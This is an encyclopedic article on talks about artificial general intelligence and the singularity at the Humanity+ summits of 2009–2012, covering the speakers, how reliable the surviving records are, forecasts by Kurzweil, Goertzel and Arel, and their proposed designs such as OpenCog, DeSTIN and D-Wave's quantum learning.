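# Talks on artificial general intelligence and the singularity at the Humanity+ summits, 2009–2012

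## The Humanity+ conferences and their talks on AI

Humanity+ is a nonprofit membership organisation that promotes transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological constraints such as ageing, disease and the current limits of human intelligence. The philosopher David Pearce co-founded it as the World Transhumanist Association, and the sociologist James Hughes was its first director. In The New School's *Transhumanism Meets Design* (2011), Humanity+ describes itself as an organisation that "advocates the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities".

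From December 2009 to December 2012, Humanity+ ran a series of conferences, first under the name H+ Summit and later as "Humanity+ @" followed by the location. The programme covered artificial intelligence alongside life extension, cryonics, art, design and politics. Some of the best-known speakers gave talks on AI, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the Mathematica creator Stephen Wolfram, and Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general intelligence. They gave their views on when human-level machines would arrive, how to build them and what goals such machines might have, shortly before large neural networks came to dominate the field.

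### What the speakers' terms meant

Narrow AI is AI for one kind of task. Scarlato noted in *Day 1 Afternoon of H+ Summit* (2010) that Goertzel's examples at Harvard were Google, self-driving cars and chess programs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to learn and reason across most tasks that people can do. The AGI Conference's *Announcement* for its 2011 meeting sets the standard at general intelligence "at the human level and ultimately beyond", which leaves open how to measure it. Geordie Rose, founder of the quantum-computing company D-Wave, told the Harvard audience that he had looked online for a definition of intelligence and found hundreds. They contradicted one another, and several would have excluded human beings, but they shared the idea of learning and adapting to the environment.

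Superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Pearce (2013) thought the term needed further clarification. In *Prophetic Narratives*, he asked how intelligence relates to sentience, and whether nonbiological machines would ever be more than "zombies", systems that act intelligently but feel nothing.

"Singularity" broadly means a predicted period when machine intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee, but the term is used for three separate claims.

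The oldest version of the singularity is the intelligence explosion. The British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used the word in this sense, for a rapid passage from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge emphasized that people cannot foresee what happens once minds greater than theirs are at work. Goertzel made a similar point at Harvard when he compared humans guessing at such an AI's actions to a cockroach predicting the genes involved in longevity. Kurzweil's version is about speed. His law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies improve exponentially and predictably, until change becomes, in a phrase from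 The Kurzweil Library's *Humanity+ @Melbourne 2012* (2012), "a rupture in the fabric of human history".

A person can easily accept one of these claims and reject another. Kurzweil's requires the curves to be predictable. In *The Power of Hierarchical Thinking*, he told the Harvard audience that they ran smoothly through both world wars, much as a gas obeys simple laws although each particle in it moves at random. Vinge claims that foresight fails, but only after greater minds arrive, so his claim is consistent with Kurzweil's. Good's claim concerns a feedback loop and includes no date.

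Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave a talk in 2007 on "Three Major Schools of Thought" about the singularity. Press coverage made few such distinctions. Myers (2009), in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*, defined the singularity as the point when machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses human intelligence", which adds a merger of people and machines to the term's other meanings.

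### The meetings and the talks

Some record survives of seven meetings. In the table, "announced only" means that a notice or schedule names the speaker but the content of the talk is lost. Whole brain emulation, a recurring subject, means running a mind on a computer by scanning a brain and simulating it in detail. Its advocates also called it "uploading" or spoke of "substrate-independent minds".

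| Meeting | Speaker | Title (or subject, where no title survives) | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine, California, 5–6 December 2009 | Ben Goertzel; Peter Voss | Subject: artificial intelligence | Announced only |
| Irvine | Todd Huffman; Randal Koene; Ken Hayworth | Subject: whole brain emulation | Announced only |
| Harvard University, 12–13 June 2010 | Heather Knight (roboticist) | Why Robots Need to Spend More Time in the Limelight | Live notes |
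| Harvard | Geordie Rose (D-Wave) | Building and using superconducting quantum circuits that learn | Live notes |
| Harvard | Stephen Wolfram | Computation and the Future of the Human Condition | Full text |
| Harvard | Itamar Arel (University of Tennessee) | Is Deep-Layered Machine Learning the Catalyst for an Artificial General Intelligence Revolution? | Live notes, opening missing |
| Harvard | Ben Goertzel | The Future History of Artificial General Intelligence | Live notes; critic's post |
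| Harvard | George Dvorsky (futurist) | Subject: machine consciousness and rights | Live notes; critic's post |
| Harvard | Patrick Hopkins (philosopher) | Why Uploading Will Not Work | Live notes; critic's post |
| Harvard | Ray Kurzweil | The Power of Hierarchical Thinking | Live notes; rough transcript |
| Caltech, 4–5 December 2010 | Ben Goertzel | Building Better Minds: A Path to, and Architecture for, Beneficial Artificial General Intelligence | Schedule; session video |
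| Caltech | Suzanne Gildert (D-Wave) | Pavlov's AI: What do superintelligences REALLY want? | Schedule; session video |
| Caltech | Paul Rosenbloom (University of Southern California) | From Cognitive Architectures to Virtual Humans | Schedule; session video |
| Caltech | Randal Koene | Advancing Substrate-Independent Minds (tentative title) | Schedule; session video |
| Caltech | Christof Koch (neuroscientist) | Advanced brain-machine interfaces | Schedule; session video |
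| Caltech | Adrian Stoica (JPL Robotics) | Speculations on robots, cyborgs and telepresence | Schedule; session video |
| Caltech | David Hanson (Hanson Robotics); Alex Peake (Primer Labs) | No titles in the schedule | Schedule; session video |
| Caltech | Michael Vassar (Singularity Institute) | Networks, Hierarchies and the Vingean Singularity | Announced only |
| Parsons, New York, 14–15 May 2011 | Ben Goertzel | Designing Minds and Worlds | Abstract; attendee's review; video |
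| Parsons | Heather Knight | Why Prometheus loves Robots | Abstract; attendee's review |
| Parsons | Ollivier Dyens | The Will of Bacteria: Rethinking the Singularity | Abstract |
| Hong Kong, 3–4 December 2011 | Randal Koene | Substrate-Independent Minds | Abstract; video |
| Melbourne, 5–6 May 2012 | No confirmed AI talk | – | Announcements |
| San Francisco, 1–2 December 2012 | Ben Goertzel | What Will Come After Language? | Speaker's notes |
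| San Francisco | David Pearce | Prophetic Narratives: Will Humanity's Successors Also Be Our Descendants? | Abstract; one-paragraph digest |
| San Francisco | Randal Koene; David Dalrymple | Subject: uploading | One-line digests |

The speakers and subjects for Irvine come from an advance notice, *Dec 5-6, 2009* (2009). An eyewitness post, Reason's *Singularity Occurs As Unsuspecting Transhumanists Attend Conference At Nearby Office Park* (2009), confirms that the meeting happened and reports a sellout crowd in the offices of a company called Eon Reality. The post highlights Pearce on empathy and a computer-graphics show of giant carbon atoms, but does not describe any of the AI talks.

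The Caltech conference had the most concentrated block of AI talks in the series, a whole Sunday morning on "Redefining Intelligence". The talk titles come from a schedule that was still incomplete, though The Kurzweil Library's *Experts to ‘redefine the future’ at Humanity+ @ CalTech* (2010), published a few days before the event, names the same speakers.

The abstracts for the conference at Parsons, a design school, survive in Plus Ultra Tech's *Transhumanism Meets Design! May 14-15, 2011 NYC* (2011), a blog post from the eve of the event. Dyens proposed a singularity without any superhuman machine, a continuum of collectives that runs from bacteria through bodies to cities. In his abstract, Goertzel promised an account of OpenCog controlling characters in virtual worlds, but the reviewer in Plus Ultra Tech's *Humanity+ @Parsons Day 1 Review* (2011) was struck by speculation about minds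 that might evolve on a water world or a gas giant, and by a stumbling robot in China. Abstracts can therefore be an unreliable guide to the talks, though readers could check this one against a video that Goertzel (2012) later posted in *Designing Minds & Worlds*.

The theme of the Hong Kong meeting, the first in Asia, was "Living Forever", which shaped its one confirmed talk on machine minds. In *SIM, by Randal A. Koene, @ H+ Hong Kong, 4 December, 2011*, Koene (2011) presented uploading as a data acquisition problem, more tractable than keeping an old body running despite countless possible breakdowns.

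There is little information about AI talks at the Melbourne conferences. The Kurzweil Library's *H+ Summit @Melbourne* (2011) advertised "AI experts" but gave no names or date. The speakers listed in IEET's *HumanityPlus @ Melbourne Conference* (2012) are the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, the designer Natasha Vita-More and the performance artist Stelarc.

The summaries of the San Francisco talks come from Catholic Exchange's *Transhumanists gather in San Francisco* (2012), a newsletter item that condenses someone else's live blog. It covers Goertzel's talk in a couple of sentences about mind reading. Goertzel gave the talk by Skype from Hong Kong and published his notes for it in *What Will Come After Language?* (2012), warning that he had phrased many things differently when he spoke.

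### Ten minutes each at Harvard

The Harvard summit is the only one of the seven that several independent observers wrote up in detail. Its official theme was "Rise of the Citizen Scientist". Ari Schulman, who blogged about it for The New Atlantis (2010), counted several dozen presenters over two days. They spoke in a college lecture hall without a stage, most for ten minutes each. Wolfram and Kurzweil had more time, but Schulman thought shorter talks would have served both of them better.

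AI was one topic among many at the H+ Summit. *Day 2 Morning Liveblogging H+ Summit* (Scarlato, 2010) lists fifteen speakers for the second morning, two of whom, Dvorsky and Hopkins, spoke mainly about machine minds. Other talks covered the biology of ageing, the abolition of suffering, military robots, a giant sphere in which scientists can "play" their data, and the history of the video game. The first afternoon had more on AI, with Knight, Rose, Wolfram, Arel and Goertzel all listed as speakers.

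Limited time restricted what the speakers could argue. Dvorsky ran out of time before he had presented all the proposals on his slides. Goertzel closed the first day by saying that AI raised important ethical questions that he had no time to discuss, according to Schulman's post on that talk for The New Atlantis (2010). If the notes on a Harvard talk contain a bold claim without a defence, it may be because the speaker had only ten minutes.

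### How far to trust the records

Ben Scarlato's live notes, published on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), have the widest coverage. IEET was itself involved in the summit, and its *Join Us At H+ Summit at Harvard* (2010) lists seven of the speakers, including Goertzel and Dvorsky, as its own. The notes are incomplete, since Scarlato admits he was distracted for the first part of Arel's talk, and the page lists Wolfram but has no notes on what he said.

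Schulman, by contrast, wrote for The New Atlantis, a journal long suspicious of transhumanism, and in his post on Goertzel he described much of the talk as "boilerplate". At least one speaker, the technologist Ramez Naam, complained that Schulman had mischaracterised him, and Schulman added an update. Because the two men had opposite sympathies, what they both report, including the rush, is fairly reliable.

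A third witness is Bryan Bishop, who typed transcripts from the back of the room and spoke at other Humanity+ meetings. The rough transcript of Kurzweil's keynote on the same site preserves much more of the wording than Scarlato does, but it contains mistakes. In it, Kurzweil says that genome data doubled every year and, a moment later, that it rose by exactly 10% a year. The transcript calls the science writer John Horgan "John Vorgan" and gives his supposed estimate of the code needed to simulate a brain as a trillion lines, where Scarlato heard a quadrillion. Both give Kurzweil's own figure as half a million. The keynote's title also changed after The Kurzweil Library's *Kurzweil to discuss the brain at H+ Summit* (2010) announced it a month earlier as "The Democratization of Disruptive Change", which is a reason to be careful with every talk known only from a programme.

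The best record is Wolfram's *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition* (2010), the full text of his talk, which lets readers follow the argument without relying on a summary. Other speakers also wrote about these events, but with less detachment than is ideal. Goertzel, for example, reported on a meeting where he had spoken.

Witnesses at the Harvard summit disagree about whether the question sessions took place. Schulman wrote that "every scheduled Q&A session was skipped", but Scarlato's notes for IEET on the keynote end with a standing ovation and the start of a question session with Alex Lightman, the conference's organiser. Such a session would fit the plan Orban (2010) described to the audience in *H+ Summit 2010 @ Harvard*. He and Lightman would put questions from Twitter to the speakers, so that listening groups in Moscow and Melbourne had the same chance as people in the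 room. However, Scarlato records no questions or answers from the session. Schulman's claim is probably right for the ordinary talks but not for the keynote. Some questions were also asked informally, including one about open access that somebody in the crowd put to the physicist Seth Lloyd.

### The Singularity Institute and its summits

The most comparable event was the Singularity Summit, a separate series. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, founded it in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, about 25 people spoke over two days each year. Myers counted more than 800 attendees at the October 2009 summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. Schulman also attended that summit. In his first post from Harvard for The New Atlantis (2010),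 he described it as far more formal than the Harvard event, held in a concert-style hall and evidently meant to seem important.

Many of the same people spoke at both series. The records of both include Kurzweil, Goertzel, Wolfram, Arel, Koene, de Grey, Naam, Hughes, the philosopher Max More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. Humanity+ announcements and schedules suggest that Voss, Vassar, Koch and David Hanson also appeared at both. The organisations overlapped too. In 2011 Goertzel was chairman of Humanity+ and an adviser to the Singularity Institute, as Dambrot noted in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011). In Australia, Ford ran both events, and signed *Singularity Summit* (2012) as coordinator of Singularity Summit Australia and of H+ @ Melbourne.

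The overlap was smallest among people who worked on AI risk full time. Yudkowsky and a colleague, Anna Salamon, spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit on giant risks and on shaping the intelligence explosion, but neither gave any of the talks in the table. Vassar is the only speaker in the table from the Institute, and at Caltech he was scheduled to speak in the Sunday afternoon session on business and the economy, after the AI session.

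## When speakers expected human-level AI and the singularity

Goertzel gave the fullest timetable at the Harvard summit, and he took its final date, 2045, from Kurzweil. Kurzweil got his dates by extending curves, and he spent much of his keynote defending that method.

### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil told the audience that people wrongly expect progress to be linear, and he gave the Human Genome Project as a counterexample. Halfway through its schedule, the project had finished 1% of the genome, and critics called it a failure. At a constant pace, the job would have taken fifty times as long as planned. But the finished share doubled every year, and 1% is fewer than seven doublings away from 100%. According to the live notes on IEET's site, Kurzweil said that the project ended a year early and that the doubling had been precise.

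Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth eventually stops for any single paradigm, meaning one way of building a technology, such as the flat silicon chip. But he argued that when a paradigm runs out, engineers move to another. He counted five paradigms in computing so far and expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. This argument rests on a fairly short track record, which doesn't guarantee that the next paradigm will be ready when the old one runs out.

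Kurzweil said the curves could not be used to predict some things, such as which company would succeed in a new technology. Some economists worried that the economy would shrink as more of it turned into ever-cheaper information. Kurzweil answered that people more than double their consumption of information technology each year because new uses keep appearing. He also applied the law to other civilisations, arguing that if hundreds or thousands of them had developed radio, many would by now be engineering whole galaxies. Astronomers see no sign of this, so he concluded that humanity is in the lead.

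Kurzweil's curves implied that the brain would be fully simulated by about 2030. In a statement that The Kurzweil Library published in May 2010, a few weeks before the summit, he said that "we are only two decades from fully modeling and simulating the human brain". By then, he expected, computers would be thousands of times more powerful than a brain, and the algorithms of intelligence would begin to improve themselves, which is Good's feedback loop. At Harvard he hurried through slides of predictions that ran up to 2029. He had long expected that by that year a machine would pass the Turing test, which means holding a conversation well enough to pass as human.

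### Half a million lines of code

Human-level AI would require the right software as well as fast computers, so Kurzweil needed the brain's design to be reasonably simple. He argued that it was, based on the size of the genome. Horgan had written that simulating a brain would take an astronomical number of lines of code. Kurzweil replied that the genome encodes the brain and is far too small to hold that many lines. He estimated that the design would take half a million lines at most. He also pointed out that the picture Horgan had used to illustrate the brain's complexity was a computer simulation.

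The arithmetic behind such figures appeared in the press that August. The biologist PZ Myers (not the Myers who wrote for Forbes) quoted it in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* to attack it. The human genome has three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounded up to 800 million. Much of the genome is repetitive, and he estimated that lossless compression would reduce it to 50 million bytes. He assigned about half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain. At 25 bytes a line, this comes to a million lines of code.

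That is twice the figure he gave at Harvard. In another essay, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil put the compressed genome at 23 million bytes. Half of that, at 25 bytes a line, is 460,000 lines, which may be where the half million came from. A factor of two hardly matters in an argument about orders of magnitude. Kurzweil was claiming only that the genome's instructions are short. He estimated in the same essay that the connections in a brain hold a million times more information than the genome, because the genome only specifies processes that start from randomness and then organise themselves.

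Myers denied that the genome contains the recipe. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. He argued that the program is the organism's development, in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that plays a role in the brain and would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's accounting. Nobody could read RHEB's function off its sequence, so biologists had to alter one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others. Deriving a brain from a genome would require simulating all of development first.

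Myers (2010) quoted Kurzweil's reply at length in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. Kurzweil said that he had forecast two decades, not the one that Myers attributed to him. He said he had never proposed using the genome to reverse-engineer the brain, and had cited it only as evidence of how complex the brain's design could be. He added that the brain is highly repetitive, with the cerebellum repeating a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times and the cortex repeating a more complicated one about a billion times.

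The May statement supports Kurzweil on the date, but his goal had become easier by August. In May he had promised to model and simulate the brain fully, whereas in August he spoke of understanding its "basic principles of operation", which is also much harder to check.

Myers was not persuaded. He argued that if a process keeps adding information as it runs, the information in the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. The number of transistors in an Intel processor does not show that operating systems and computer games must be simple, and a perfect emulator of the chip would not include *Halo: Reach*. Neurons of the same type also differ in important ways that the genome does not specify. Finally, he complained that Kurzweil had never said how much of the brain scientists already understood, so the exponential had no starting value.

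The two men were partly addressing different questions. Kurzweil's point was that a short program can produce something enormous. But a description is short only for a machine that can read it, and a genome is read by a living cell, in a body, in a world full of things to learn from. A programmer without those would have to supply them. Large language models have since given Kurzweil some indirect support, because the code that defines and trains one is short and nearly everything else in it is learned. But engineers did not find that code by reverse-engineering the brain, and a program's length is a poor guide to how long people will need to discover it.

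The complaint about the starting value seems to me the more damaging one for the date.

The genome project's researchers knew the genome's length in advance, so 1% had a definite meaning, but nobody has such a total for the brain. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), which took a position between the two men, made the related point that the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complexity they find. It broadly accepted Kurzweil's account of technological progress, but not his use of it to predict when individual breakthroughs would happen.

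### Goertzel's toddler and Arel's demonstration

According to Scarlato's notes, Goertzel wanted to build an AI toddler and thought it could be done in two or three years with adequate funding, or in a decade without it. He expected a powerful artificial scientist, able to read biology papers and use laboratory instruments, to come eventually, but the notes give no year for it. He predicted that by 2030 everything would be on one big network, with people "jacked into" it. He joked about Kurzweil's "iron-clad certainty" but thought 2045 was roughly right for the singularity.

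Eight months before, at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Goertzel had offered a much earlier date. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he recalled his 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and said that he now had seven years left, which points to 2016. The ten years had assumed that people really tried, and he finished by asking for money and C++ programmers. The two dates are compatible if 2016 was what a serious effort could achieve and 2045 was what he actually expected. But nobody can test the 2016 date, because he can always reply that the effort was never made.

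Arel's timeline was shorter. He asked the same 2009 audience who expected AGI within ten years, and was surprised when only about a fifth raised their hands. The blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) heard nothing in the talk to support such a date. Another attendee, in notes posted to an online group, called Arel "awfully vague about results" and recorded him claiming only that AGI was possible within ten years.

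At Harvard, Arel said that AGI would be here soon and that he planned to demonstrate something in a year or two, or by mid-2012. No public demonstration of general intelligence appears to have followed. Arel was right to back deep learning early, but his later companies made narrow AI products that each did one kind of job. SpeechTEK's *Connect with Itamar Arel* (2019) dates his departure from the University of Tennessee to 2013 and lists him as a co-founder of Binatix, which applied deep learning to financial trading. He then ran Apprente, a voice-recognition company that McDonald's agreed to buy for its drive-through lanes, according to Globes' *McDonald's buys voice AI co Apprente*. His next company, Tenyx, made voice agents for customer service and was sold to Salesforce, according to Sidley (2024), the law firm that advised Tenyx on the sale.

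### Dates at other venues

Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, declined to give a date. "We don't know the year," she told the 2009 summit, according to Bishop's rough transcript. She also set aside Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) and other models of accelerating change. Her argument was about what would happen once human-level AI existed, so it did not depend on whether that AI arrived in 2020 or 2100.

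Surveys from the period also covered people who did not speak at the summits. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported on participants at AGI-09, a research conference held in March 2009. The same three researchers had published a summary in Humanity+'s magazine, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), which put the sample at 21 people, all but four of them active in AI research. The researchers asked participants about AI passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and reaching superhuman intelligence.

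Most of these experts doubted that $100 billion a year would speed up progress much. Several thought it would slow the field down, because researchers would turn to making money and to administration. This is slightly at odds with Goertzel's appeals for funding, although several respondents favoured modest grants to a variety of groups, which is closer to what he asked for.

In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied risks to humanity, polled participants at its conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011) reports 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity or social skills. Two respondents thought this impossible. Of those who gave years,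 none thought the chance of such a machine would reach 50% before 2030.

Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012–13 about a lower bar, AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the combined results. For each survey, the table shows the median year by which respondents thought AI had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of meeting that survey's bar.

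| Survey | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | Third-grade pupil | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

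The samples are small and not random. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take their own poll "with a large grain of salt". They also asked respondents how likely IBM's Watson was to beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median estimate was 64.5%, and Watson won.

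The dates given at the H+ Summits and the AI-risk venues hardly differed. Goertzel and Arel were optimistic at both, and Goertzel gave his earliest date at the Singularity Summit. The Oxford respondents' date for a 50% chance was about a decade later than that of the AGI-09 respondents, but they were judging a harder milestone. The gap between both groups and mainstream AI researchers was much wider. Goertzel and colleagues cited a 2006 poll of academics, most of whom did not work on AGI, in which 41% expected computers to take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% answered "never". By contrast, Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that nearly half of 60 respondents from the 2011 AGI conference expected AGI before 2030.

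### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The decade Goertzel had allowed for building a toddler-level AI ended in 2020 without one. At a conference in 2024, he forecast human-level AI within three to eight years, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027*. By then, language models could pass school examinations without having learned about the world as a child does, which was the path he had planned for AI. One of the AGI-09 experts had suggested that a machine might pass a third-grade test through advances in language processing "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

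There has been more progress toward an artificial scientist, at least in mathematics, where AI has now proved major conjectures. One of the Oxford respondents had said that once AI mathematicians were as good as the best humans, human-level AI would follow within five years. But Goertzel's artificial scientist was supposed to be a biologist that could run laboratory instruments, which mathematical proofs don't require.

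Forecasts have moved towards Kurzweil's dates. In AI Impacts' table of surveys, researchers polled in 2022 gave human-level AI an even chance by 2060. In a larger survey a year later, 1,714 researchers gave it an even chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. Heads of AI companies have named earlier dates. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted that remark with a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts expected slower progress. Informed people now argue over 2029, and 2045 no longer looks especially early. Kurzweil's expected route to human-level AI has held up less well than his dates. The leading systems came from training large networks on text and other data, and a full simulation of a human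 brain is still far off with four years left until 2029.

At Harvard in 2010, Kurzweil said that solar power was only eight doublings, at two years each, from meeting all of the world's energy needs, which put the date at 2026. Eight doublings multiply a quantity by 256, so he must have assumed that solar met about 0.4% of those needs in 2010. The forecast has failed by a wide margin. In 2024 solar supplied roughly 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar supplied between 1% and 2% of the total.

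Kurzweil's solar forecast was off mainly because he overestimated solar's starting share of energy by a factor of about ten. Solar electricity met only a few hundredths of 1% of energy needs in 2010, so it needed nearly twelve doublings to meet them all, not eight. He was close on the growth rate, as solar generation doubled about six times between 2010 and 2024, or once every two and a third years. Myers had also asked him for a starting point in the case of the brain.

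## How speakers proposed to build a general intelligence

The speakers agreed much more on when a general intelligence would arrive than on how to build one. At the Harvard summit, Goertzel wanted to assemble a mind from specialised parts, Arel wanted to train one, and Rose hoped that quantum hardware would speed up the training. Wolfram thought engineers could find useful programs by searching for them instead of designing them. Kenneth Hayworth, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, proposed copying an existing brain.

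### OpenCog and the virtual dog

In his slides, Goertzel described OpenCog as a collection of learning methods that share one memory. Each kind of knowledge had its own method because he doubted that a single algorithm could handle them all.

For facts, OpenCog uses probabilistic logic networks. It stores concepts and the links between them, and each link carries an estimate of how often it holds and how much evidence supports the estimate. Suppose a virtual dog has learned that 80% of the things its owner throws are balls, that fetching a ball earns praise 90% of the time, and that fetching anything else earns praise 12% of the time. It can then estimate how often fetching a thrown object earns praise:

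P(praise | thrown) = P(ball | thrown) × P(praise | ball) + P(not ball | thrown) × P(praise | not ball) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.74

The calculation assumes that thrown balls earn praise as often as other balls do. Such assumptions are often false, but they let the program reason about combinations that are new to it. Noah Goodman of MIT, who also spoke at the Harvard summit, was working on similar inferences with a programming language called Church. Ronald Bailey wrote in *Plastic Brains, Femmebots, and Aliens Watching TV*, his Reason article on the first day, that Goodman considered it a big step toward flexible machine intelligence.

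Skills in OpenCog are small programs, and a system called MOSES evolves them. It starts from a program that partly works, tries many variations, and builds a statistical model of which changes work well together, so that later variations are better than random ones. Economic attention networks determine what the system processes. The system gives items in memory an artificial currency when they help with a current goal and charges them rent while they hold its attention. A second currency determines which items stay in memory. Goertzel separated sensory memory, which holds perceptions, from episodic memory, which holds the system's past experiences.

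The virtual dog was a working example. Goertzel's company had developed such pets for online worlds, where people taught them tricks by demonstration. To teach "fetch", one person threw a stick and another brought it back. The software stored the episode, searched for a short program that would reproduce the behaviour, and tried it out. The owner then scored the attempt by praising or scolding the dog.

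Goertzel then showed a video of a robot at Xiamen University in China avoiding obstacles. Scarlato noted that it ran the same code as the dog, with some extra software for perception. A chair in a virtual world comes with a data tag that identifies it, but a robot has to recognise the chair from sensor data.

The videos showed that one control program could run two very different bodies. They could not test Goertzel's larger hypothesis, that the methods would help one another whenever one got stuck. The dog also avoided most of the problem of perception, where learned systems later had their first big successes.

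Goertzel and his collaborators have since been rebuilding OpenCog as Hyperon, which reached an alpha release in 2024. Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, keeps the shared network of facts and programs, and can use neural networks as components. It is still a research platform and has not matched the abilities of the leading language models.

### Arel's layers and rewards

Arel wanted a machine to learn to perceive by itself and then learn from rewards how to act. He described the perception part, a system called DeSTIN, in a 2009 paper with Derek Rose and Robert Coop. An attendee at that year's Singularity Summit, in notes posted to an online group, singled out the paper as relevant to Arel's talk there. The attendee also compared Arel's view of the brain to that of Jeff Hawkins, who had popularised the idea that the cortex repeats one basic circuit in a hierarchy.

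DeSTIN is a pyramid of identical nodes that can learn from unlabelled images. Each node in the bottom layer receives a small patch of an image, such as four pixels by four. It groups similar patches into clusters, or states, and learns which state tends to follow which as the image changes. It passes a belief, meaning a probability for each state, to the next layer. Each node there clusters the beliefs of several neighbouring nodes below in the same way, so higher layers can represent larger and more abstract features.

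At each moment, a node updates its belief by this rule:

new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, c) × old belief in s

The sum runs over all the node's previous states s, and c is the state to which the node above currently gives the most weight. The first factor is the evidence from below, and the rest is the node's prediction from the recent past and the wider context. If a smudge could be an eye or a wheel, and the node above gives the most weight to a face, the lower node gives more weight to an eye.

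The second half of Arel's design was reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In an abstract for the 2011 AGI conference, Arel (2011), in *Reward Driven Learning and the Risk of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence*, pointed to evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people and other animals learn this way. At Harvard he stressed "strategic thinking", which takes account of later rewards as well as immediate ones. In the standard mathematics, the agent maximises

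r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where each r is a reward and γ is a number below one. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about 35% of its full value, so a patient plan can beat a quick payoff.

Arel had reasonable evidence for the perception half of his proposal. He cited progress in speech analysis and image recognition, and said some systems had reached human level in those settings. He had little evidence for the combination beyond the analogy with the brain, but *Reason* reported that he thought the necessary pieces were already available.

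Of all the designs, Arel's has held up best in outline. *Deep Machine Learning* (Ng, Lee and colleagues, 2013) already described important successes in speech, vision and language. By 2026 deep networks dominated AI, and developers of the leading language models trained them first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. These systems did not descend from DeSTIN, whose nodes learned mostly from their own inputs, whereas the successful networks used backpropagation, which adjusts every layer at once to reduce a single measure of error. Goertzel later tried to connect DeSTIN to OpenCog as a perception system.

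### Quantum hardware for learning

Rose argued that learning is essential to intelligence under any sensible definition. Much of machine learning is optimisation, or finding the settings that give the smallest error, and D-Wave built machines to do this. If quantum hardware could find better settings, or find them sooner, machines might learn better.

According to Reason, Rose argued that brains do not and cannot make use of quantum mechanics, but Scarlato heard him allow a remote possibility that they do. His case didn't depend on the answer, because a machine might exploit physics that brains do not.

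Rose's main evidence was a car detector, which he called the best ever made. Google and D-Wave had presented it in December 2009. The method begins with many weak detectors, each of which looks for a simple feature and votes on whether a picture contains a car. Training means choosing which detectors to keep, so as to minimise

Σ (average vote − correct answer)² + λ × (number of detectors kept)

The sum runs over the training pictures, and λ sets a penalty for complexity. With N detectors there are 2ᴺ possible selections, too many to check one by one. On D-Wave's chip, each quantum bit represents whether to keep or drop one detector, and the hardware is meant to settle into a low-energy state that corresponds to a good selection.

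The experiment showed that a small quantum chip could help train a working detector, but not that quantum effects made the detector good. The researchers had already reported that their method beat rival methods when ordinary software did the optimising, so the formula may explain the detector's performance. They also compared the detector with only a few alternatives, which is weak support for "best ever". Hartmut Neven, who led Google's side of the work, was more careful than Rose. In *Learning From Examples Using Quantum Annealing*, he presented it as an open question whether the hardware gave learning any advantage.

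Physicists and computer scientists were arguing about D-Wave at the time. In *Hopefully my last D-Wave post ever* (2009), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson attacked the publicity. A reader with a background in machine learning objected that Aaronson had offered no substantive criticism and that the paper had explicitly stated its resource requirements. One dispute was about entanglement, a kind of correlation between particles that has no classical counterpart. In *in defense of d wave* (2009), Dave Bacon suspected that exponential speedups required entanglement but thought that smaller ones might not.

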